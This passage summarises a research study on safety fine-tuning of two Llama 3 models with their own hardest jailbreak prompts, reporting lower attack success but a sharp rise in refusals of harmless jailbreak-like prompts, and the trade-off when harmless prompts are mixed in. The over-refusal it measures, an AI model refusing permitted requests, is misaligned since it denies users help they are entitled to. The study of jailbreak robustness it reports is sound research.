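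Safety training can also make models refuse far more harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers from them. Attack success rates fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts during training reduced these refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, but attack success rates rose by two to six percentage points.

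Gupta and colleagues also trained on a random selection from the same pool, a control that many image studies lacked. With harmless prompts mixed in, attacks succeeded 35–50% less often after training on the hardest half of the pool than after training on a random half, a difference of about three percentage points.
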